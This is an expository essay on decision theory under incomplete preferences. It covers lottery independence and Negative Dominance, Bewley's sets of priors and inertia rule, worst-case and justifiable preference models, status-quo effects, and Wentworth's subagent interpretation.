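In *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) studied lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes and answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. The paper uses a continuity axiom that requires preferences to be preserved in the limits of sequences. If there are countably many outcomes in total, an ordering can be represented by a set of utility functions exactly when it satisfies this axiom and independence. If there are uncountably many,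 some ordering satisfies both axioms but has no such representation.

Leonetti's negative result doesn't contradict the theorem about money between zero and a million dollars, because the two use different notions of a limit. In the sense used by Dubra and colleagues, sure prizes of $1, 50 cents, 33 cents and so on converge to a sure prize of $0, because the value of any continuous utility function at those prizes converges to its value at $0. Leonetti's result allows utility functions that jump at zero, so these prizes do not converge and the axiom doesn't apply to them. The axiom therefore covers fewer sequences and restricts the agent less. None of these difficulties arises for a finite list of careers.

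Leonetti also considers preferences without transitivity or continuity, assuming only independence and that each lottery is at least as good as itself. For any set of outcomes, a family of sets of functions then represents the agent's preferences, and X ≽ Y holds exactly when each set contains at least one function on which X scores at least as high as Y. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) develops related models for agents with uncertain beliefs.

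### Can a lottery be better than an option when none of its prizes is?

All the lottery theorems above rely on independence, which has a consequence that some philosophers reject. A fifth option, C, which scores (2.5, 2), illustrates it. The agent has a gap between C and A+, which scores (2, 4), and another between C and B, which scores (4, 1). But an even chance of A+ or B scores (3, 2.5), which is higher than C on both functions. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to C, although it prefers neither prize to C.

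In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes an axiom that rules this out. Under Negative Dominance, an agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This is hard to deny when preferences are complete. The axiom is weaker than the principle behind Hare's coin-toss puzzle, which compares the outcomes on heads and on tails separately. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) point out in *Share the Sugar* that Hare's principle conflicts with stochastic dominance, the rule that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones improves a lottery. Negative Dominance is compatible with that rule, so someone who accepts the bonuses in Hare's puzzle can still object to choosing the lottery over C.

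In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Lederman describes Mira, who collects both items and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between what she owns and a trade that brings four matchsticks for two marbles, or four marbles for two matchsticks. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two trades she makes. She gains one of each item on average, so judging by the average, she should prefer the toss to what she owns. The objection is that nothing seems to explain this preference, because Mira doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake and, however the coin lands, she will make a trade that she didn't prefer to keeping what she owns.

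Lederman says the problem arises because averages lose information about how the good and bad features are distributed among the prizes. In the careers example, an even chance of C or C with a raise also scores (3, 2.5), so the agent must be indifferent between that lottery and an even chance of A+ or B. Yet the agent is sure to get something at least as good as C from the first lottery, and something it does not prefer to C from the second.

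The case for accepting the verdict assumes only that Mira is neutral about risk when only one kind of item is at stake, which is a much weaker assumption than averaging. She is then indifferent between what she owns and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and likewise for marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she owns and a lottery with four equally likely results: gain four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, gain four marbles, or lose four marbles. Adding four marbles to the result in which she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result in which she loses marbles, improves the lottery, so she must prefer the improved lottery to what she owns.

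Next, we group the results in pairs. In one pair, Mira gains four marbles and either loses four matchsticks or keeps the ones she has. Because she is neutral about risk, this pair is worth the same to her as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other pair is worth the same as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. By independence, the improved lottery is exactly as good as the coin toss between the two trades, so Mira must prefer the coin toss to what she owns.

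Anyone who keeps Negative Dominance has to give up a step in this argument. Lederman gives up independence and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance is consistent, even if it ranks lotteries by their average value whenever all their prizes are comparable. But in that theory, Mira can be indifferent between her collection and each of two gambles, but not between her collection and a coin toss that decides which gamble she plays. Lederman admits that the usual explanations for violating independence, which appeal to a dislike of risk, do not seem to apply here. He has also found no simple formula for the preferences.

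Another solution keeps independence and adds more utility functions. Suppose we add the function from the table's construction that gives 1 to anything at least as good as C and 0 to everything else. C scores 1 on this function and an even chance of A+ or B scores 0, so the agent no longer prefers the lottery. Lederman uses functions like this to show that sets of utilities are compatible with Negative Dominance. But they make the agent extremely cautious, unlike most people with gaps in their preferences. It would not prefer a lottery with a 99.9% chance of C plus an enormous raise and a 0.1% chance of A- to C itself, because the lottery scores only 0.999 on the new function.

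The verdict is also more natural if u₁ and u₂ belong to two people, because choosing C would give both of them less expected utility than the lottery. Tarsney and colleagues combine Negative Dominance with a related principle about what is better for each person to argue against incomparability. They think the most natural response for those who still believe in incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance, especially if they take a gap to mean that it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct. We saw earlier that every weighted average of u₁ and u₂ ranks at least one of A+ and B above an option with C's scores, though not always the same one. So on the indeterminacy view, it is definitely true that at least one of the prizes is better than C, but neither prize is definitely better than C.

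That explanation is unavailable to anyone who, like Chang, thinks that neither option is better and that nothing is left to settle. They must either accept a preference that no comparison of prizes explains or give up independence, and with it the representation by u₁ and u₂. Accepting the preference seems less objectionable for an agent that evaluates risks by those two functions, since both favour the lottery. But the result is strange under the inertia rule, because an agent that holds C will exchange it for the coin toss and end up with A+ or B, even though it would have refused to exchange C for either directly.

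## What changes when the doubt is about probabilities?

So far the agent has known every probability and has been unsure only how to value the prizes. In the opening section's bet on a new drug, the doubt was about the probability of success, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called a prospect risky if people know its probability distribution and uncertain if they do not. He thought uncertainty was very common in economic life, and he attributed profit to the entrepreneur's willingness to invest when the outcome is uncertain.

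The distinction has no consequences in the standard theory, because the agent assigns a single probability to each event and treats it as if it were known. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, found one implication of this disturbing. If two people with the same goals, options and information make different decisions, and each decision is the only best one given that person's probabilities, then their probabilities must differ, so they should be willing to bet with each other. Yet people disagree about shared decisions all the time and rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks. Each might suspect the other of having secret information, but Bewley found this hard to reconcile with how fond people usually are of their own decisions. He hoped that Knight's idea would also explain missing insurance markets and undiversified portfolios. He had turned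 to it after failing to explain rigid wages by risk aversion and asymmetric information.

### Bewley's two theorems

Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one. An act is a list of payoffs in utility, one for each state. If the only states are that the drug passes and that it fails, a ticket that pays 1 if it passes is the act (1, 0), and a sure payment of 0.45 is (0.45, 0.45). Theorem 1 concerns an agent's strict preferences between acts, both now and after learning that some event has occurred. It has six assumptions:

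1. After learning that an event has occurred, the agent considers only payoffs in the states that remain possible, and ranks acts as it would have ranked them beforehand if they paid nothing in the other states.
2. The agent prefers an act that pays at least as much in every state and more in some state.
3. Strict preference is transitive, and no act is preferred to itself.
4. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers every act close enough to X.
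5. Independence holds for mixtures of acts.
6. If an event has a known probability, a ticket that pays 1 if it occurs is interchangeable with a sure payment equal to that probability.

From these assumptions it follows that there is a closed convex set Π of probability distributions, or priors, such that

X ≻ Y exactly when Σ π(s)x(s) > Σ π(s)y(s) for every π in Π,

where x(s) and y(s) are the payoffs in state s. Every prior gives each state a positive probability and gives events of known probability their known values. When the agent learns something, it updates each prior separately by the usual rule for conditional probability and then applies the same test.

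The proof resembles the one for lotteries, except that a plane through the origin now corresponds to a list of weights, one for each state. Since more is better, the cone of preferred differences contains every list of payoffs with a gain in some state and no losses. A plane with the whole cone on one side must therefore have positive weights. Rescaling the weights to add up to one turns them into probabilities. The rule is strict unanimity, in keeping with the fourth assumption.

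Bewley said that the proofs were essentially already in the work of Aumann and the statisticians Smith and Walley. He regarded his emphasis on inertia as the new part. He needed only half of the result for his economic applications, namely that a preferred act has a higher expected value under every prior. He thought the converse was of little interest there.

Theorem 1 takes payoffs in utility as given. In Theorem 2, an act instead gives the agent a lottery over consequences in each state, a framework that Frank Anscombe and Aumann had introduced in 1963. Bewley adds the assumptions that the agent has a complete ranking of these lotteries, the same in every state, and that it is not indifferent between all consequences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then provides a single utility function. Replacing each lottery with its expected utility turns the act into a list of numbers, and Theorem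 1 provides the priors. This agent's gaps come only from its beliefs, so it can have none between the careers in law and philosophy, which are both consequences, and it ranks all consequences.

### Buying and selling prices

The ticket pays 1 if the drug passes, which has probability π. Buying it at price c has an expected gain of π − c, which is positive for every π from 0.3 to 0.6 only if c is below 0.3. Selling it has an expected gain of c − π, which is positive for every π in that range only if c is above 0.6. At any price in between, the agent has no preference between trading and not trading, so under the inertia rule it neither buys nor sells. This leaves a gap between the most it will pay for the ticket and the least it will accept.

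The agent is cautious about both buying and selling. When it considers buying, it uses the lowest probability of a gain in its range, and when it considers selling, it uses the opposite end of the range. An agent whose priors run only from 0.4 to 0.5 would trade at more prices. Bewley suggests that entrepreneurs may accept uncertain investments that others don't because they have smaller sets of priors.

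With two states, the lowest and highest probability of one state determine all the preferences. With three or more, they may not. Suppose the trial can end in failure, partial success or full success, and that the agent's set consists of these three priors and all their averages:

| Prior | Failure | Partial success | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| π₂ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
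| π₃ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Each result has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The agent accepts a gamble that loses 5 on failure, wins 10 on partial success and wins 2 on full success, because the gamble's expected value is positive under all three priors and so under any average of them. A second agent's set contains every distribution that gives each result a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. This set gives every event the same probability range as the first agent's, but it also includes the prior (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), under which the gamble has an expected value of -1/6. The second agent therefore has no preference between taking the gamble and declining it.

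The theory also makes the agent's attitude to a bet independent of the bet's size. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, objects to this with an example. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportion, and someone has seen nine black balls in fifteen draws. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is favourable if the probability of black is above 0.4. It seems reasonable to take this bet but have no settled preference about the same bet with a $1.5 million win and a $1 million loss. By independence, someone who values money linearly must accept both or neither. Hill instead requires more confidence in a belief when more is at stake, so an agent may rely on a narrow set of priors for the small bet and a wider one for the large bet. He keeps independence and transitivity only where the agent has a determinate preference.

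### When do two agents bet?

Suppose Ann considers buying the ticket on the drug from Bob. She buys only if the price is below her lowest probability, and he sells only if it is above his highest. They can agree on a price exactly when Bob's highest probability is lower than Ann's lowest. If Bob's range is 0.3 to 0.6 and Ann's is 0.5 to 0.8, they do not bet, although Ann is clearly more optimistic. If her range is 0.65 to 0.8, they can trade at 0.62. Two agents with single probabilities of 0.45 and 0.46 would be willing to bet at 0.455.

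If they can bet on any combination of states, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a more general condition. Some bet appeals to both exactly when their sets of priors have no member in common. A shared prior rules out every bet, since under that prior one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss. If the sets don't overlap, a plane separates them, and its coefficients are the payoffs of a bet that both accept. Such a bet can exist even if their probability ranges overlap for every event. Suppose Ann's set is the one in the table, and Bob is certain that the right distribution is (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). His probability for every event lies within her range, but she will accept the gamble on the three results and he will take the other side.

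The same caution can prevent insurance. Suppose someone who would lose 1 if the drug passed wants to buy the ticket as insurance. With priors from 0.3 to 0.6 and utility linear in money, this person will buy only below 0.3, and someone with the same priors will sell only above 0.6. Bewley points out that the absence of trade here is not a market failure, since there is no exchange that both would prefer to what they have.

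### When tastes are incomplete too

A person may be unsure both how likely the drug is to pass and how much to value each result. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane described such an agent by a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) discusses one of their examples, which has two states and three prizes. The worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. One pair gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1. The other gives state 1 a probability of 0.3 and the middle prize a utility of 0.4. The pairs could belong to two members of a board that acts only by consent.

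Multiplying probability by utility gives the value of receiving a prize in one state and the worst prize in the other:

| | Best prize, state 1 | Middle prize, state 1 | Best prize, state 2 | Middle prize, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Second pair | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.8 | 0.185 |

As with u₁ and u₂, adding the average to the set doesn't change any unanimous preference. But the average doesn't correspond to any pair, because it makes the middle prize worth 0.325 of the best prize in state 1 and about 0.23 in state 2, as if tastes depended on the state. So the same preferences can be represented either with beliefs and tastes kept separate or with the two mixed.

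Adding strict preferences can even leave no pair that agrees with the agent. Suppose the agent also strictly prefers the middle prize to a 10% chance of the best prize, and a 40% chance of the best prize to the middle prize. Each original pair makes one of these comparisons a tie, so neither agrees with the new preferences. Averages that give both pairs positive weight still agree, but none is a probability paired with a utility function. Seidenfeld and his colleagues, who took strict preference as basic, therefore developed a representation by utilities that come as close as one likes to being the same in every state.

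Nau starts from weak preference and assumes that it is preserved in the limit, so the representing sets are closed. He finds that the usual state-independence axiom is too weak when preferences are incomplete. The axiom extends an agent's ranking of two lotteries given one event to other events, but an agent with many gaps in its preferences may have few rankings to extend. In one example, the axioms guarantee only that an act is worth at least 0.5, although every probability-utility pair consistent with the agent's preferences makes it worth at least 0.564. Nau proposes a stronger axiom that removes this difference and ensures that the representing set consists of such pairs and their averages.

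Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, gave axioms on strict preference for models in which beliefs and tastes are both incomplete. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, obtained such models from weak preference. In the version that separates beliefs and tastes most cleanly, the agent has a set of priors and a set of utility functions and consults every combination. Bewley's second theorem covers the case of a single utility function.

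Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, isolate the beliefs by comparing a bet on an event with a lottery that offers the same two prizes at known odds. Every utility function in the set gives the larger prize a higher value, so the better option is whichever is more likely to deliver that prize. The range of winning chances at which the agent has no preference therefore matches its range of probabilities for the event. For the drug, this range is 0.3 to 0.6 whatever the prizes are. Doubt about tastes shows up separately, as the range of sure sums that the agent cannot rank against a lottery with known odds.

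This separation causes a problem if the agent is a group. Both board members prefer the middle prize to a lottery that gives a 50% chance of the best prize in state 1 and the worst prize otherwise. The first member values the two options at 0.1 and 0.05, and the second at 0.4 and 0.15. Combining every prior with every utility function adds a pair with the second member's probability and the first member's utility. Under this pair, the middle prize is worth 0.1 and the lottery 0.15, so an opinion that neither member holds removes the unanimous preference. The separate sets suit a person whose doubts about the facts are unrelated to their doubts about value.

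*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) shows that a form of partial completeness, together with independence and continuity, limits the agent's doubt to either probabilities or utilities. The agent then has either a single utility function with a set of priors or a single prior with a set of utility functions.

These results reveal a person's beliefs only if the value of a prize is the same in every state. Suppose a patient thinks the drug equally likely to pass or fail, but would value money twice as much if it failed. The patient will bet as if the probability of failure were two-thirds. Nau stresses that preferences alone cannot distinguish this patient from one who believes that probability is two-thirds and values money equally in both states. Making the preferences complete does not help, because complete preferences can also depend on the state,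 as *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) points out.

### The worst-case rule

An agent with a set of priors can also have complete preferences. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent that values each act at its lowest expected utility over the set. Since this gives every act a number, the agent can rank them all. It values the ticket on the drug at 0.3. If it starts with no stake in the trial, it buys the ticket below 0.3 and sells it above 0.6, just as an agent that requires unanimity would.

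The two rules differ when the agent already has something at stake. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays 1 if the drug fails. The lowest probability of failure is 0.4, so the worst-case rule values its position at 0.4. If it buys a ticket that pays 1 if the drug passes, at price c, it will have 1 − c whatever happens, which is an improvement when c is below 0.6. If it sells such a ticket, its position is worth c − 0.2, which is an improvement when c is above 0.6. The gap between its buying and selling prices has closed, so for these trades it behaves as if it had a single prior of 0.6. Under unanimity, what the agent already holds cancels out of the comparison, so it still buys only below 0.3. Bewley concluded that people who follow the worst-case rule would be very apt to buy insurance, and he preferred his own theory as an explanation of why people often do not.

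The worst-case rule does better with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Suppose that 30% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because adding yellow to each bet raises both probabilities equally and so cannot reverse the ranking. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* shows that ranking bets by their lowest expected utility does fit both choices, since that value is 0.3 for red and 0 for blue, but 0.3 for "red or yellow" and 0.7 for "blue or yellow". Under unanimity neither pair of bets is ranked, so Bewley acknowledged that Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict his theory.

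*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) connects the two rules by giving one agent two sets of preferences. Its objective preferences are those it can convince others are right, and they may be incomplete. Its subjective preferences are those others cannot convince it are wrong, and they are complete because the agent eventually has to choose. Two conditions link them. Consistency requires that if X is objectively at least as good as Y, it is also subjectively at least as good. Caution requires that a sure outcome be subjectively at least as good as an uncertain act unless the act is objectively at least as good as the sure outcome.

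Suppose the objective preferences follow the unanimity rule, and the choice is between the ticket on the drug and a sure payment c. If c is at most 0.3, the ticket is at least as good under every prior, so by consistency it is subjectively at least as good. If c is above 0.3, the payment is better under some prior, so by caution it is subjectively at least as good. By continuity, the ticket is subjectively as good as a sure 0.3, its lowest expected value. The same argument gives every act a sure equivalent, and transitivity then ranks any two acts by their lowest expected values. This worst-case rule keeps every strict unanimous preference, because if X has a higher expected value than Y under every prior in a closed set, X's lowest expected value is also higher than Y's. The rule is therefore a completion of Bewley's ordering.

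The subjective preferences satisfy independence only for mixtures with sure outcomes. Suppose the agent knows nothing about two states and, by symmetry, is indifferent between the acts (1, 0) and (0, 1). Mixing each act equally with (0, 1) produces (½, ½) and (0, 1). Only the first mixture removes the uncertainty, so Gilboa and colleagues think the agent can reasonably prefer it.

They admit that caution is a much more demanding assumption than consistency. Caution makes the agent take a sure 0.31 over the ticket even though nearly all of its priors favour the ticket. Without caution, an agent that otherwise satisfies the worst-case axioms can use a smaller set of priors for its choices than for its objective preferences. If its choices also satisfy full independence, that smaller set contains just one prior, and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer that values the ticket at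 somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

### Several sets of priors

The opposite extreme from unanimity is to count X as at least as good as Y whenever its expected utility is at least as high under at least one prior. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied this rule in 2011 and called such preferences justifiable. They are complete but not transitive. For example, a sure 0.35 is at least as good as the ticket under the prior 0.3, and the ticket is at least as good as a sure 0.55 under the prior 0.6. But a sure 0.35 is not at least as good as a sure 0.55 under any prior.

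*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* treats both rules as special cases of generalized Bewley preferences. The agent has several "selves", each with its own set of priors. It counts X as at least as good as Y if some self finds X at least as good under every prior in its set. With only one self, this is the unanimity rule, and with only one prior per self, the preferences are justifiable.

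One self might have priors from 0.3 to 0.4 and another from 0.5 to 0.6. The second self approves of choosing the ticket over any sure payment up to 0.5, and the first approves of choosing any sure payment of at least 0.4 over the ticket. The agent is therefore indifferent between the ticket and 0.42, and between the ticket and 0.48, although it prefers 0.48 to 0.42. This violates even a weak form of transitivity, which says that comparisons with an uncertain act should never reverse the ranking of two sure outcomes.

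The paper proves that generalized Bewley preferences with this weak transitivity always have a representation with a second test, which requires every self to have at least one prior that favours X. With this test, the ticket in the example is at least as good as payments up to 0.4, rather than 0.5, and payments are at least as good as the ticket from 0.5, rather than 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5, neither is at least as good as the other. If X needs to pass only one of the two tests, the preferences are complete, but the reversals return. Preferences that are both complete and weakly transitive have a representation that averages the results of the two tests, which would put the ticket's value at 0.45.

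## What does the inertia rule tell an agent to do?

The worst-case rule settles every choice by completing the agent's preferences. Bewley left them incomplete and added a rule about behaviour. Incomplete preferences alone require only that the agent not take an option when it prefers another available one, which Bewley calls the maximality assumption. Given a choice between A+ and B, the agent may take either. Bewley introduced the inertia rule because he thought all such choices would be arbitrary without a further assumption.

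### The rule from two starting points

Let S be the set of available options, including the status quo s. If the agent strictly prefers nothing in S to s, it keeps s. Otherwise it takes some option x in S such that x ≻ s and no y in S satisfies y ≻ x.

In the four-option example, suppose the agent starts in the legal career, A, which scores (1, 3) on u₁ and u₂. It accepts A+, which scores (2, 4). It then refuses philosophy, B, which scores (4, 1), because u₂ would fall from 4 to 1. The order of the two offers doesn't matter here, because the agent also refuses B when it holds A. An agent that starts in philosophy refuses A+, because u₁ would fall from 4 to 2. It also refuses law with a second raise, and moves only for the third. Two agents with the same preferences and the same offers can therefore end up in different careers, and neither will want to trade places.

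The rule does not always single out one option. Suppose D is a job at another law firm that offers more interesting work and a smaller raise, and scores (3, 3.5). An agent at A prefers both A+ and D to A, but has a preferential gap between A+ and D. If both offers arrive together, it may take either. If they arrive one at a time, it takes whichever comes first and keeps it. Bewley accepts that nobody can predict decisions from preferences alone in such cases.

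### Bewley's three versions

The inertia rule requires a status quo, which the usual model of a planner lacks. In that model, the agent chooses at the outset a plan for its whole life that covers everything that might happen, so no option counts as the one it already has. Bewley dealt with this problem in three ways.

His first version applies only to surprises, meaning offers that the agent had either not thought of or given probability zero. The status quo is the plan the agent was following when the surprise came. The agent changes plans only if the new plan has a higher expected value under every prior, and the plan it adopts becomes the status quo for the next surprise. These are whole plans, so a lawyer who unexpectedly receives an offer from a philosophy department compares the rest of her life with and without the move, including whatever she would have done later in either career.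 The rule also requires that she can still carry out the old plan, so it doesn't apply if her firm has just closed.

If an agent foresees its offers, the inertia rule needs a different definition of a new opportunity. In Bewley's second version, certain actions become available at each date, always including the option of not using the new opportunities. The payoffs from different dates' opportunities add up. A plan has the inertia property if it uses new opportunities only when doing so is better under every prior than leaving them unused. Each opportunity is compared with leaving it unused, so an accepted offer doesn't necessarily become the status quo for later ones.

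Some problems have no undominated plan with this property. One example is the drug trial with a probability of success, π, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The agent knows it can first buy a ticket that pays 1 if the drug passes, and later one that pays 1 if the drug fails, each for 0.45.

| Plan | Expected gain | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the "pass" ticket | π − 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
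| Buy the "fail" ticket | 0.55 − π | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Buy both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither ticket is an improvement when it arrives, whether or not the agent already holds the other one, so an agent whose plan has the inertia property buys neither. But buying both yields 0.1 for certain, so the plan to buy neither is dominated.

Bewley's Theorem 3 excludes such cases by assuming probabilistic independence, which is different from the independence axiom about mixtures. For any choice of one of the agent's possible probability distributions for each date's payoffs, the agent's set must contain a joint distribution that has these as its marginal distributions and treats the payoffs as independent across dates. What the agent knows when an opportunity arrives must also be independent of what that opportunity will pay. If these conditions hold, along with a minor condition that different final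 states differ in some payoff, then an undominated plan with the inertia property exists.

The proof builds the plan one date at a time. The plan leaves a date's opportunities unused if doing so is undominated. Otherwise it uses them in an undominated way that beats leaving them unused. For each date, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a prior under which that part of the plan has the highest expected value. Independence lets us combine these priors into one prior in the agent's set. Since payoffs add across dates, the whole plan has the highest expected value under that prior, so no other plan can beat it under every prior.

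If the second ticket were instead on an election, with the same price and range of probabilities, refusing both tickets would be undominated. Refusing both is best for someone who gives each event a probability of 0.4, and independence ensures that the set includes such a prior. When both tickets are on one trial, refusing the first is best only if π is at most 0.45, and refusing the second is best only if π is at least 0.55, so no prior makes refusing both best.

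The assumption rules out many choices. The theorem doesn't cover careers, because the value of moving to A+ depends on whether the agent has already moved to B, so the payoffs are not additive. It also doesn't cover insurance, which pays out in exactly the states where the buyer loses something else, although reluctance to insure was one of the things Bewley wanted inertia to explain.

For applications, Bewley recommends a third, looser version of the rule. If the agent has not planned how to respond to an opportunity, it takes the opportunity only if doing so is an improvement as judged when the agent notices it. This includes offers the agent would have thought possible if it had considered them. Bewley pictures an agent with a simplified model of its situation and a rule of thumb for turning models into plans. When the model changes, the agent keeps its rule of thumb as long as the resulting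 plan is undominated in the new model. If the plan is dominated, the agent switches to a rule of thumb whose plan is better under every prior.

Bewley proposes an experiment that illustrates how the first and third versions differ. The experimenter shows subjects a photograph of a stranger and offers them a series of lotteries on the stranger's age, each as a replacement for the last one they accepted. On the loose version, each lottery they accept should be at least as good as the one it replaces under the same set of priors. The surprise version implies only that each accepted lottery is better than nothing, because subjects expect more offers.

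### Does rationality require inertia?

Bewley does not think rationality requires inertia, which he calls "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality." He considers a person rational if they do the best they can, with reason and the available information, to further their own interests and values. If those interests and values don't rank two plans, neither choice goes against them. He grants that switching to a plan the agent cannot compare with the status quo would be as rational as staying put.

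This seems right for a single choice, but it would justify the opposite rule just as well. An agent with a taste for novelty might leave the status quo unless it strictly preferred to stay. It would then move from A+ to B and from B to A, losing its raise. Inertia blocks the move from A+ to B, and Bewley argues that it prevents money pumps in general. That is a reason to prefer inertia to novelty or arbitrary choice, but not yet a reason to prefer it to maximizing one fixed one-way utility, which would also prevent the loss.

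The two tickets show a more serious difficulty, which is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when each choice is rational. Each refusal is permissible on its own, but an agent that foresees both offers and refuses both has followed a dominated plan. The surprise version avoids this, because an agent cannot plan for an offer to which it assigns zero probability. Bewley adds that false assumptions are irrational only when there is good reason to doubt them. But someone who has received an unexpected offer every year for ten years has good reason to doubt the assumption that no more will come.

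The loose version of the rule is not protected by surprise or independence, and Bewley's own insurance example shows that ignoring even an unlikely offer can lead to a dominated plan. He defends the loose version as sensible for an agent that cannot plan for everything. He says more computing power would not help, because the limit is imagination. Since nobody can follow a complete plan, people must sometimes change their minds, and inertia reduces how often they do so and how many new alternatives they must consider. This is a good argument for having some simple policy, but a weaker one for refusing the second ticket when the agent already holds the first and simple arithmetic shows that the pair is worth more than it costs.

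### What counts as the status quo?

Bossert and Suzumura (2007) mention two natural candidates for a reference option: the agent's previous choice, if it is still available, and the goods it holds at the start. Bewley's surprise version uses the current plan. These can conflict. Suppose a lawyer in A has arranged to leave next month for B, and her firm unexpectedly offers her A+ if she stays. She should accept if the reference option is her current job, because A+ is better than A, but she should refuse and leave for philosophy if it is her plan, because A+ is not an improvement on that.

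Third, the status quo could be whatever someone else describes as the default. Suppose an employer's form lists five posts, A-, A, A+, B and B-, and marks one as the post the agent will get if it doesn't reply. B- is philosophy with a pay cut, which scores (3, 0).

| Marked default | Posts the agent prefers to it | Post the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| A- | A, A+ | A+ |
| A | A+ | A+ |
| A+ | none | A+ |
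| B | none | B |
| B- | B | B |

The agent's preferences and the list of posts are the same in every row. The employer can steer the agent into law or philosophy by choosing the default, which need not be a post anyone would keep. Marking B- as the default leads the agent to B, because B is the only post better than B- on one function and no worse on the other. The economist Mark Dean notes that because status quos are powerful, governments and firms have made use of them.

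Bewley's surprise version offers some protection because the status quo is the agent's own plan, and Bewley doubts that an experimenter could manipulate it, since true surprise is so hard to produce. An agent that plans to stay in A can ignore which box the employer has ticked, as long as it can still stay there. But if a reorganization has abolished its old post, the agent has no old plan to fall back on, and the employer's form may supply the only status quo.

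The agent's choices also depend on how an employer or trader divides up the offers. When the two tickets on the drug come separately and the agent judges each on arrival, it refuses each one. If a trader sells them as a package for 0.9, the agent buys it, because the package pays 1 whatever happens.

*Rational Choice with Category Bias* uses the agent's endowment only to pick out a category, and takes the best available option in that category as the reference point. If the categories are law and philosophy, marking A-, A or A+ as the default gives the same reference point, A+, so the employer's choice among defaults within a category no longer matters. However, the result now depends on how the options are categorized. If the categories were government and private posts, B and A+ might belong to the same one, and finding the best option in it would require a comparison that the agent in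 our example cannot make.

### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a similar rule a different interpretation. In his essay *Why Subagents?*, an agent prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. A single utility function could rank pepperoni above or below mushroom, but Wentworth objects that this treats the agent as having a hidden preference. He proposes that the agent is like a committee of two, in which one member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. Each can veto any change that leaves it worse off.

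Members of Wentworth's committee block a swap only if it would make them worse off, so a swap that leaves every member exactly as well off goes through. The inertia rule keeps the status quo unless something is strictly better. The difference is larger if the inert agent requires a strict improvement on every utility function, as in Bewley's theorems. Such an agent would refuse to exchange the earlier lottery M for A+, which ties with M on u₁ and beats it on u₂, but the committee would accept.

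Wentworth's main examples are systems whose behaviour depends on their history. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if they have come from Philadelphia. To model this, he splits New York into two internal states, one for each route. The person can't move directly between these states, so there is no preference between them. In a financial market, the hidden state is how wealth is distributed among the traders. A trade goes through if it makes none of them worse off, and no trader will give wealth away just to move the market to another distribution.

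Wentworth concludes that such a committee can represent any system with consistent preferences, and he suggests that human minds may work this way. The mathematical claim is sound for finitely many options, but it gives little support to the suggestion about minds. Every reflexive and transitive ordering has a multi-utility representation, so a committee can represent such preferences whatever mechanism produced them.

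The interpretation matters more when the members are real. Two traders who each have a veto can agree that one will accept a loss today in return for a gain tomorrow, which two utility functions in a list cannot do. Wentworth later changed his view in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make such commitments. A reply to *Why Not Subagents?* calls the original policy a "myopic veto rule". The name also suits the inert agent, which compares each offer only with what it currently has.

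### Models that build in a status quo

Bewley started with incomplete preferences and added a rule. Other economists have started with choices that depend on a status quo and asked what could explain them. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory of this kind that includes standard choice theory as a special case. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, gave simpler axioms for it when there are finitely many options:

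- With a fixed status quo, or with none, the agent chooses consistently from larger and smaller menus.
- If the agent leaves x for y, it strictly prefers y when choosing between the two without a status quo, and it would have chosen y alone if y had been the status quo.
- A status quo so bad that the agent would leave it for anything else on the menu has no effect on the choice. For example, someone choosing between jobs in Boston and San Diego should not be influenced by the fact that the alternative is homelessness.

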